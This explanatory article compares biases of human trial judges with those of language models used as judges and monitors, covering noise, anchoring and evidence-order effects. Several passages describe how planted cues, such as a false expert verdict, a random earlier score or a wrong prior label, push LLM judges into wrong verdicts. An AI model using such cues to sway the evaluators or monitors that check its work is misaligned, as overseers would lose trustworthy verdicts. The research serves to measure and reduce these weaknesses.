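# Do the biases of human judges reappear in language models used as evaluators and monitors?

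## What is compared, and how a bias is measured

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to text with text. Developers increasingly use these models not only to write but also to evaluate, for example to mark another model's answers, pick the better of two summaries, or decide whether software does what its user asked for. A model used this way is called an LLM (large language model) judge. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) list three uses for its verdicts, which are measuring how good a model is, improving a model through feedback, and labelling or generating data. A bias in the verdicts can therefore end up in a ranking, a dataset or the next model.

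Psychologists and legal scholars have run many experiments on how well people judge. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed this research in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*. They call judges excellent decision makers on the whole, but conclude that they depart from impartiality in systematic ways. Most of the experiments behind that conclusion use written materials, so researchers can try much the same manipulations on a language model. It is harder to tell whether the model makes the same mistake, because human judges and LLM judges decide different things and researchers often measure their mistakes differently.

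### The forms of an LLM judge

The simplest output an LLM judge can give is a score. In MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 two-part prompts, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a new model's answer with one from a fixed older model and returns A, B or a tie. Ayyagari (2026) used both benchmarks in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) prefer pairwise choices to scores, arguing that context easily sways a score when there is no reference answer for comparison. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that forcing a judge to pick a winner can overstate the evidence that one answer is better.

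Other judges give a yes/no verdict. The safety judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) read an item and return UNSAFE or not.

An agentic judge can use tools to run code or inspect files before it decides. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) that had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and scored the run 0.99 out of 1.

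A typed decision model receives a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each, say 0.83 for answer A and 0.17 for answer B, without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that most of these models are language models retrained to return probabilities. They found that a typical LLM judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict.

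Finally, a monitor checks an AI system's actions for error or danger. If a coding agent is about to delete a directory, the monitor reads the command and the steps that led to it, then returns an alarm or a level of suspicion. The alarm is a yes/no verdict and the level of suspicion is a score, but a missed alarm lets the deletion go ahead rather than just lowering a model's rank on a leaderboard.

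### What a trial judge decides, and how to experiment on one

Trial judges rule on motions, such as requests to dismiss a case or exclude evidence. When there is no jury, they also find the facts, decide guilt or liability and set damages. In criminal cases they usually choose the sentence. Some of these tasks resemble those of LLM judges. A ruling on a motion is like a yes/no verdict, a prison sentence is like a score in months, and deciding which of two witnesses to believe is something like choosing between two answers. But trial judges' decisions can seldom be checked against a known correct answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that the right size of a damages award is inherently hard to measure, whereas a mathematics problem given to an LLM judge has a solution. Experiments on human judges therefore mostly show that a decision changed, and only sometimes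 that it was wrong.

In a typical experiment, researchers hand out a written case at a judicial conference and ask each judge to decide it alone and anonymously. Each judge is randomly given one of two versions, which are identical except for one detail. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, describe a case about a schoolteacher who lost his right arm after a delivery truck sideswiped him. In one version, the plaintiff's lawyer had said at a failed settlement conference that his client wanted "a significant monetary payment". In the other, the lawyer had demanded $10 million. The 37 judges who read the vague version awarded a median of $700,000, and the 38 who read the $10 million demand awarded a median of $1 million. Because the judges were assigned at random, the $10 million figure is the best explanation for the difference.

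Researchers also study real cases, but these rarely differ in only one detail. A well-known study of Israeli parole decisions found that the chance of parole fell from about 69% at the start of the day to under 20% before lunch. This looked like an effect of hunger or fatigue, but critics pointed out that prisoners with lawyers, who do better anyway, tended to come up early in each session. Random assignment rules out that sort of accident, but experiments are less realistic. A judge answering a questionnaire has no defendant in the room and no appeal to fear, and Rachlinski and Wistrich concede that it is less certain whether judges use the same mental shortcuts in actual cases.

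### Bias, noise and plain error

Judges can also disagree when no irrelevant detail has influenced them. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist told Nesterak that bias is the average of the errors, noise is their variability, and both add to the total error.

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months, and a court's judges give 30 months on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 8 months. Then the bias is 6 months, the noise is 8 months, and the mean squared error is 6² + 8² = 100. Noise contributes more to this error than bias does, although people would complain about the harshness.

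Comparing people with models requires a narrower definition of bias than Kahneman's, which covers any error that persists on average. Here, a bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by an irrelevant cue, which is a feature of the presentation that should not change the verdict, such as a random number or the order of two answers. Noise is variation between verdicts on the same case, with no systematic direction. Whatever remains is plain error. For example, an LLM judge that cannot follow the algebra will pass the same faulty proof every time, whoever wrote it and wherever it appears on the page, so the judge is wrong but not biased. A useless judge that fails every piece of work would also be unbiased in this sense.

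Most research on noise in human judgment concerns differences between judges. Some US immigration judges grant asylum in a high percentage of cases and others almost never do, so the outcome depends on which judge gets the case. With models, researchers can also give the same judge the same case repeatedly. Ayyagari found that verdicts can vary even when the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, is at zero. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same material ten times at that setting, about 5% of its verdicts flipped. On borderline items, where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. The amount of noise also depends heavily on the model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on one of the benchmarks.

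A judge can be consistent and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 on self-agreement but clearly favoured answers in one position. When every pair appears in both orders, a fair judge would choose each position 50% of the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from that. Repeating the same question would not reveal the bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

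### The basic test

To find a bias, researchers hold the case fixed, change one irrelevant cue and compare the verdicts. Brown and colleagues did this with the database run by adding one sentence, which told the judge that an expert had already screened the run and found it inadequate. The judge again confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

The test is valid only if the cue is irrelevant, and many arguments about particular results begin with whether it is. An expert's opinion is often useful evidence, but in the database case it was irrelevant because it was false and the judge had checked the facts itself. Rewriting an answer in a sadder tone may also make it less clear, and then a lower mark could be deserved.

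Experiments on people and models also differ in design, which affects every comparison between them. A human judge who has read the truck case cannot read it afresh with a new number, so experimenters compare two groups of judges and cannot tell whose verdict the number changed. A model can start each request with no memory of the last one, so researchers can show it both versions of every case and count the cases in which its verdict changes. They can repeat this thousands of times, whereas the truck experiment had 75 participants.

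### The measures

The simplest measure of bias is a difference in percentage points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels one of two answers as new and the other as old, then swaps the labels. If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time when it is labeled "new" and 48% when it is labeled "old" (invented figures), the bias toward the "new" label is 12 percentage points. This measure works for both people and models, and it shows the direction of the bias.

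Sentences, damages and scores come in different units, so researchers often divide the shift by the spread of the verdicts. The result is Cohen's d:

d = (average with the cue − average without it) / standard deviation

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, ran 25 experiments on more than 2,200 judges and found that a judge's politics made either no difference or a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a d of 0.25). By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Comparing a d from people with a d from a model requires care, because d depends on how much the responses vary as well as on the size of the effect. If a cue adds 3 months to sentences that vary by 12 months from judge to judge, d is 0.25. If it adds the same 3 months to the sentences of a model that varies by only 1 month from run to run, d is 3. The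 model looks twelve times as biased only because its sentences vary less.

Neither measure shows whether the cue caused errors. Brown and colleagues measure this with the harmful flip rate, the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is present. If a judge gets 80 of 100 cases right without the cue, and the cue turns 12 of those 80 into mistakes, the rate is 15%. In their experiments it reached 40%. They took the majority of three verdicts with the cue and of three without it, which reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it in borderline cases. A judge that returns "pass" 70% of the time will still produce a majority for "fail" in about 22% of such triples, whether or not the cue is present.

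Lukassen and colleagues subtract the noise directly, in a set of bias tests that build on those of Ye and colleagues. They send each prompt twice unchanged and once with the cue. The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is merely repeated. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stay the same when the cue is added. The excess is the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond those that repetition changes:

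E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose a hypothetical judge has a CR of 0.96 and an RR of 0.85. Its verdict changes in 15 of 100 cases when the cue is added, but 4 in 100 would have changed anyway, so E is 0.11. A second judge with the same RR but a CR of 0.86 looks equally biased by RR alone, but its E is only 0.01 because it is inconsistent even without the cue. The correction can also change a ranking. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by RR, but in only three by E.

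E can slightly understate the bias of an inconsistent judge, because a chance flip sometimes cancels one that the cue caused. It also counts flips in either direction, so readers need a second measure to see which way the verdicts went.

### Three senses of "reappear"

Suppose a model, given the truck case, also awards more when it sees the $10 million demand. The human bias has reappeared in the sense that the award shifts in the same direction. This is weak evidence of any deeper similarity, because there are only two possible directions and a match could easily happen by chance.

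A stronger claim is that the shift varies across conditions in the same way for humans and models. Testing this means checking, for both, whether a larger number causes a larger shift and whether clear evidence reduces it. Brown and colleagues found that their cue had steadily less effect as its wording weakened from "definitely" to "might". If human reviewers showed the same gradient, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

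The strongest claim is that the bias has the same cause in models as in humans, and it has the least evidence. *Blinking on the Bench* explains the human results by quick intuitions that slower reasoning fails to override. In support, it reports that 252 Florida judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and that most of their mistakes were the tempting ones. A flipped verdict doesn't show that a model reached it in the same way. Brown and colleagues sorted harmful flips by comparing each model judge's investigation with and without the cue, and found three routes to the same wrong verdict. Some judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the cue, some made up evidence for it, and some stopped looking as soon as anything seemed to confirm it. A remedy for one of these may not help with the others. For instance, making a judge investigate longer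 doesn't help if it already has the right answer and then abandons it.

A judge's stated reasons don't reliably reveal a bias either. In *The Silent Judge*, the labels shifted verdicts, but none of the written justifications mentioned them. Human judges' explanations are not much more reliable. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but whose decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

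## Anchoring: the pull of a number or an earlier score

Anchoring is a shift of a judgment toward a number that the judge has already seen. The number is the anchor, and psychologists call a shift toward it assimilation. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the classic demonstration, in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune. The participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Even an absurd anchor can shift an estimate. Mark Bennett, a US judge who reviewed this research in 2014, describes an experiment that asked people whether Mahatma Gandhi was older or younger than 140 when he died. They then guessed his age at death as 67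 on average, compared with 50 for people who had read 9 instead of 140.

Judges and juries often encounter anchors in court, where plaintiffs request a specific sum, prosecutors recommend a specific sentence, and the law rarely sets an exact figure. LLM judges encounter them too, because developers often leave an earlier score in the prompt when they ask for a new one.

### Damages and interest rates

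*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 US magistrate judges, who handle pretrial matters and some civil trials in the federal courts. In the anchoring problem, a delivery truck with faulty brakes had hit an electrician, who spent months in hospital and could no longer use his legs. The judges decided how much the delivery company should pay him. Half of them first ruled on a motion from the company to dismiss the case because it fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a lawsuit of this kind in federal court. The man's losses were obviously far larger, and virtually every judge denied the motion. Yet considering it lowered the average award by 29%, from $1,249,000 among the judges who had not ruled on the motion to $882,000 among those who had.

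The whole distribution moved, so the gap between the averages wasn't just the result of a few enormous awards. The 25th percentile was $288,000 with the motion and $500,000 without it, and the 75th percentile was $1,000,000 with it and $1,925,000 without it.

The same researchers later tested numbers that judges had to ignore by law. They asked bankruptcy judges to set a new interest rate on a truck driver's loan. All the judges read that the original rate was irrelevant, as the Supreme Court had recently held, but only half read that it was 21%. Those judges set an average rate of 7.13%, compared with 6.33% for the rest. In the case of the schoolteacher who lost an arm, some judges learned that his lawyer had offered to settle for $175,000. The offer was inadmissible, but the judges who knew about it awarded an average of $612,000, compared with nearly $1.4 million for the others.

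Even an award mentioned on a TV show can anchor judges. In one experiment, administrative law judges read about a secretary whose supervisor had insulted her with racial epithets and fired her when she complained. In her testimony, she mentioned a court TV show in which a similar plaintiff had won damages. The judges' median award was $6,250 when the testimony left out the amount that plaintiff had won, and $50,000 when it gave the amount as $415,300.

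Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, concede that most of these anchors may have carried real information. A 21% interest rate suggests that the lender thought the driver might not pay. A plaintiff who will settle for $175,000 may be less badly hurt than he sounds, and even a hopeless motion might reflect the company's honest belief that the claim was worth little. A judge influenced by such a number may be breaking a rule of evidence, but is not necessarily reasoning badly. A cleaner test needs a number that is obviously irrelevant to the case.

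### Sentencing by dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack ran that test in Germany and published it as *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They read that the prosecutor was demanding either three or nine months on probation, and that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Those who saw the higher demand still gave longer sentences.

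Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so in the next experiment junior lawyers with some courtroom experience threw the dice themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a total of 3 or 9. Each lawyer wrote the total on the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand, said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and then passed sentence. Although 79% said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, the average sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9. The difference of 2.53 months is 42% of the six-month gap between the anchors.

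Other German experiments used sources that a judge might encounter. In one, a journalist telephoned and asked whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year. In another version of the call, the number was three years. The participants were told not to answer, but those who heard one year gave an average sentence of 25.4 months, and those who heard three years gave 33.4 months. In another experiment, experienced trial judges followed a sentencing demand that came from a first-year computer science student. Experience didn't protect the judges from anchoring in these studies, but it made them more certain of their sentences.

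The dice experiment is the best evidence that a meaningless number can move a legal judgment, but it had only 52 participants. Rachlinski and colleagues also find it hard to imagine what the participants thought the dice were for, and suspect that some may not have taken the exercise seriously. A lawyer who has just written "9 months" in a box marked as the prosecutor's demand might reasonably guess that the researchers want the number to influence the judgment.

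### How strong the effect is in people

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom had legal training. The average Cohen's d was 0.58 in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one. The effects for the magistrate judges (0.42) and the dice-throwing lawyers (0.80) were both a little below the average for their kind of study.

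These averages are probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish an experiment that found nothing. When Bystranowski and colleagues estimated the missing results and added them, the averages fell to 0.40 and 0.62, which is still a moderate effect. Legal professionals anchored slightly less than lay people in both kinds of study, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

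If people follow anchors because anchors are informative, relevant anchors such as awards in similar cases should have a much stronger effect than irrelevant ones. Their data show only a tiny difference in the studies with a control group, with a d of 0.59 for relevant anchors and 0.52 for irrelevant ones. In the studies comparing high and low anchors, demands from the parties had a larger effect (1.08) than irrelevant numbers (0.72), though this difference could also be due to chance. Information may therefore explain part of the anchoring effect, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

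Outside the law, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effect sizes and reports a large average difference between estimates made after high and low anchors, 0.825 on a scale close to Cohen's d. The effect stays large after a correction for unpublished results, but it shrinks or disappears when the number is present and people aren't asked to compare it with anything.

The reason anchors work is less clear. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. According to a later theory, selective accessibility, considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so someone who has wondered whether a textbook costs $7,000 then thinks of expensive textbooks. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) cast doubt on that account in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. A third theory is that the anchor distorts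 the scale people use to answer. People who have just estimated the weight of a raccoon give a lower weight for a giraffe, although they don't think of the giraffe as any shorter. Bystranowski and colleagues found that the evidence did not decide between the last two theories. Because there is no agreed human mechanism to look for in a model, the comparison has to rest on the direction and pattern of the shifts.

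### The dice test on a typed decision model

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the dice experiment for Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe AI. They gave Jev a shoplifting case, preceded by a line saying that someone had tossed two dice and giving the sum. Jev then assigned probabilities to sentences on a scale from three to nine months, and the researchers took the weighted average as the implied sentence. For example, equal probabilities on six and seven months would imply 6.5 months. They collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12.

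Jev's implied sentence was 6.25 months when the sum was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. This difference of 0.30 months is in the same direction as the German lawyers' 2.53 months, but about an eighth of the size. It equals 5% of the distance between the anchors, compared with 42% for the lawyers.

Cohen's d would give the opposite ranking. The confidence interval that Imperatrice and colleagues report implies that Jev's answers to the same prompt typically differ by about 0.07 months. Dividing 0.30 by 0.07 gives a d of about 4, five times the lawyers' 0.80. That d is high only because Jev's answers vary so little, so the comparison in months is more informative.

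Even in months, the two results are only loosely comparable. The lawyers threw the dice, recorded the total as a prosecutor's demand and compared it with their own idea of a fair sentence, while Jev only read that the dice had been thrown. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that numbers mentioned in passing like this have little or no effect on people, so people might have shifted their sentences just as little under Jev's conditions. Jev's answers could also vary less, because its scale ran only from three to nine months, while the lawyers' sentences ranged from one month to twelve.

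Jev's low confidence is another reason not to make much of its sentences. On a scale where 100% means that all the probability is on one answer, its average confidence never rose above 17.6%, and it was 0.8% when the dice summed to 12. A model that gave every sentence on the scale the same probability would imply six months. Jev's answers all lay between about 6.2 and 6.8 months, so they may have reflected little judgment of the case that the dice could bias. The implied sentence also did not rise steadily with the dice, but fell between sums of 2 and 4 and generally rose from 5 onward. The test shows that an irrelevant number can affect Jev's output, but it is weak evidence of a human-like pattern.

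### An earlier score in the prompt

Many developers will show an LLM judge earlier scores, though few will show it an irrelevant number such as a dice roll. In a common arrangement, one model writes a text and a judge scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the program returns the text for revision, and the judge then scores the new draft. If the program includes the old score with that draft, the old score can anchor the new one.

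Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote one answer to each task, with instructions to make it competent but not exceptional. Eight other models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

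Each judge scored each answer under three conditions. The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. The revision prompt added that the answer was a revision. The anchored prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The answers never changed, so a judge that based its scores only on their quality would give the same average score in all three conditions. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 192,000 calls, of which about 185,000 returned a usable score.

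The table compares the anchored prompt with the baseline, using the figures that Kapetanovic and colleagues report.

| LLM judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
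| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, by more than the choice of texts could easily explain, though only narrowly for Gemma and the 70B Llama. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B. The two increases in acceptance at the bottom of the table could be due to chance. Larger models were not clearly less affected, since among the three Llamas the smallest shifted most but the middle one shifted least.

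The last column matters most to a developer. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 points, so a program that uses Claude as its judge would send back many more texts for revision because of an unrelated number. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest d, but its acceptance rate fell by only three points. Its scores vary little, which inflates d, and few of them crossed the threshold.

The effect also depended on the task, but temperature made little difference. Averaged over the judges, the anchored prompt lowered scores by 0.28 in creative writing, 0.32 in summarisation and 0.34 in factual questions, but by only 0.05 in code review. Perhaps code gives a judge more to check, though the experiment didn't test that. Something similar may happen in people. Bennett cites a review of negotiation experiments in which anchors had less effect on negotiators who had plenty of other information.

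Scores also fell when they had room to rise, so starting near the top of the scale does not fully explain the drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline average between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23.

A more serious problem is that every prior score was a failing one. This suits a program that only sends back rejected texts, but the experiment doesn't show whether an earlier 5 would have raised the scores. The experiments on human judges are stronger here because they include high anchors that raised awards and low ones that reduced them. The experiment on models cannot separate the effect of the number from the effect of being told that an earlier judge had rejected the work. The anchored prompt also differed from the revision prompt in its layout and attempt number. The eight models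 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may respond differently.

### Does the size of the number matter?

If a score moves toward an anchor, an earlier score of 1 should pull it down further than an earlier 3.9. People show this pattern as long as the numbers are plausible. In a mock trial that Bennett describes, jurors awarded an average of about $90,000 when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $100,000, and the average rose with each larger request, to about $422,000 for a request of $700,000. The pattern disappears when the anchors are absurd. People who had considered whether the average temperature in the Antarctic was above or below 700°C gave almost the same estimate as people who had considered 900°C.

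Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for the pattern in GPT-4.1's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, before it picks one, so researchers can see how close it came to writing a different score. They chose a creative writing task on which the anchored prompt had a strong effect. At baseline, the score had a 93% probability of beginning with a 5 and a 7% probability of beginning with a 4. Under the anchored prompt, a first digit of 4 was practically certain, and it made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. The average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36.

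They describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the earlier score matters but its size hardly does. Llama 3.2 3B showed a faint version of it, and the two larger Llamas barely reacted on this test. On a summarisation task, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27, which looks much more like how people respond to plausible numbers.

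### An earlier label

An anchor can also be a label. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a system that checks text-message campaigns against the rules. A small model had classified each message as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. Human reviewers had established the right answers, and the small model was right on 219 messages and wrong on 222. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again.

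On the 222 mistakes, GPT-4.1 found the right label 21.6% of the time when given only the message. Telling it that this was a second attempt made little difference (23.0%). Adding the earlier, wrong label to the prompt cut the rate roughly in half, to 11.3%.

For the other 219 messages, the researchers planted a wrong label in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without it, so the harmful flip rate was at least 10%.

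### Is it rational to follow an earlier score?

An earlier score is normally evidence. If a colleague has given an essay a 2, a sensible marker who was thinking of a 4 might wonder what the colleague had noticed. The judges in these experiments could not have known that the prior scores were random, because the prompt presented them as real. On this view, the models did nothing wrong and the researchers gave them false evidence.

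The objection can be made precise. Suppose the judge forms its own view of the text and then averages it with the anchor, giving the anchor a weight w between 0 and 1. The score then shifts by

shift = w × (anchor − own view)

The best value of w depends on how reliable the two scores are. If their errors are independent, the average is most accurate when

w = own error variance / (own error variance + earlier judge's error variance)

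If two judges are equally reliable, each should give the other's score a weight of w = 0.5. A random number contains no information about the correct judgment, so its weight should be zero, but the lawyers who threw dice gave their number a weight of about 0.42.

Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test whether their judges were averaging the anchor with their own scores, but their figures for GPT-4.1 on the summarisation task allow a rough calculation. Under averaging, the anchor's weight equals the rise in the score for each additional point in the anchor, which was 0.267. The average anchor was 2.475, and GPT-4.1 gave the text 4.245 without an anchor. The predicted shift is therefore 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245) = −0.47, close to the observed shift of −0.43. The weight is modest, since it would be correct if the earlier judge's error variance were about 2.7 times GPT-4.1's own.

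The creative writing task is less clear. The score fell by 0.64, while the probabilities hardly changed with the size of the anchor. This doesn't rule out averaging, because those probabilities cover only the first digit of the score. A judge that started from 5.00 and gave the anchor a weight of 0.25 would also show an average fall of about 0.64. Its scores for the four anchors would be roughly 3.98, 4.24, 4.49 and 4.72, and three of these four begin with a 4, so the first digit would barely change. But averaging cannot explain why GPT-4.1's score had already dropped to 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision and gave no earlier score.

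Two other versions of the summarisation prompt provide better evidence against averaging. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score, the slope fell to almost zero, so averaging predicts almost no shift, but the score still fell by 0.46. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, averaging predicts a fall of 1.00, but the score fell by 0.63. Averaging therefore matches one of the three prompts. At least when told to disregard the earlier score, GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to the fact that the text had failed before, rather than to how badly it had failed.

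Even where averaging fits the data, it may be the wrong way to score a revision. The prior score belonged to an earlier attempt, and the prompt identified the answer as a revision. A low mark for a first draft is weak evidence about a second draft that may have fixed its faults. Suppose a revised text deserves 4.2 and the first draft got 2.0. With a weight of 0.267 on the earlier score, the revised text receives 3.6 and goes back for another revision that it doesn't need.

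The compliance data give the objection more support than the drop in corrections suggests. Without seeing an earlier label, GPT-4.1 labeled about 49% of the 441 messages correctly, almost exactly the same share as the small model. A label from an equally accurate source deserves some weight. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so the experiment could measure the harm of following labels but not the benefit. In a real system, about half of the labels would have been right, and following those might have fixed some of GPT-4.1's own mistakes.

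But the formula for w assumes that the two judges make independent errors, and these two did not. GPT-4.1 repeated 66% of the small model's mistakes without having seen them. A label from a source that shares so many of the judge's mistakes adds less information than an independent one would, so it should get less weight. And when a second judge is used to catch the first judge's errors, its agreement with the first is useful only if it reached that judgment separately. With the earlier label in the prompt, GPT-4.1 repeated 82% of the small model's mistakes.

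## The order of evidence within one case

Judges have to take in the evidence of a case in some order, and that order may affect the verdict even if they all end up with the same facts. Researchers have measured three effects of this kind. An evidence-order effect is a change in the verdict when the judge sees the same facts in a different order. An interim-verdict effect is a change caused by the judge giving a provisional opinion partway through. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the first or the second of two answers because of its place on the page.

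### Why the order should be irrelevant

In probability theory, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of each piece of evidence, which is how many times likelier that evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent:

odds after = odds before × strength of one piece × strength of the other

Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, a police test multiplies them by 6, and a laboratory report divides them by 12. The odds end at 1 to 2 whichever piece of evidence comes first. If one piece changes how much the other should change the odds, the separate factors depend on the order, but the final odds are still the same.

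The order of evidence can affect people's judgments, but not always in the same direction. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier experiments. In one from 2002, people put the probability of guilt at 72% when a strong prosecution came before a weak defence, and at 75% when the defence came first. This is a small recency effect, meaning that later evidence counted for more. Other experiments found primacy, where earlier evidence counts for more. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued in 1992 that neither effect is universal, and that evidence is most persuasive when it is presented in story order.

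### Six Polish cases

Wojciechowski and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people without legal training. The participants read summaries of six real Polish cases and rated each defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Every summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. In the incriminating part of one case, the police found a powder on a man, a quick test suggested amphetamine, and he confessed to having bought some. In the exonerating part, a police laboratory found that the powder was not amphetamine and contained no banned drugs.

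The experiment varied two things independently in a 2 × 2 design. The incriminating part came either first or last, and participants gave a rating either only at the end or also after the first part. Each case therefore had four versions, and each participant saw only one.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), Bessis, Wills and colleagues translated the six cases into English and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. They collected 720 final ratings from each model, compared with 715 from the human participants. Each trial was a new conversation, so the model could see its interim rating from that trial but nothing from other trials.

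The table shows the average final ratings. The order effect is the rating with the incriminating evidence last minus the rating with it first.

| Who judged | Interim rating | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
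| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

All six order effects were positive, so the people and both models gave more weight to the evidence that came last. GPT-4o's effect was at least as large as the human one, and GPT-5.2's was about a third the size of the human one. None of the three rewrites of the models' instructions removed the effect.

Bessis and colleagues assigned cases to versions at random, so the four groups of trials contained slightly different mixes of cases. Because some defendants looked much guiltier than others and each group had fewer than 200 ratings, the mix alone could produce GPT-5.2's difference of 0.23. After correcting for this with a statistical model, they still found a clear order effect for GPT-5.2 across the two rating conditions together.

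### Were the judges any better?

The human rows of the table combine judges with the other participants, and judges supplied only about a third of the ratings. Wojciechowski and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and report an order effect of 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for lay people. The effect for judges is about 1.3 or 1.4 points on the original scale, close to the average of the two human rows. GPT-4o was therefore slightly more sensitive to order than the judges, and GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive.

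The judges may have been less biased than the lay people, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. There were also few attorneys and prosecutors. The lead author, himself an attorney, recruited the legal professionals through his own network, so they may not be typical of Polish courts.

Participants also read the booklets at home, unsupervised, so they could have turned back to the first part before giving a final rating. Wojciechowski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 52 psychology students in a classroom, where they could check the procedure. They found both the order effect and the interim-verdict effect again.

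### Why later evidence might count for more

Kristi Costabile and Stanley Klein found that mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts when incriminating evidence came late, possibly because they remembered late evidence better. Better recall is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's recency effect, because the whole case is still in the prompt when the model answers.

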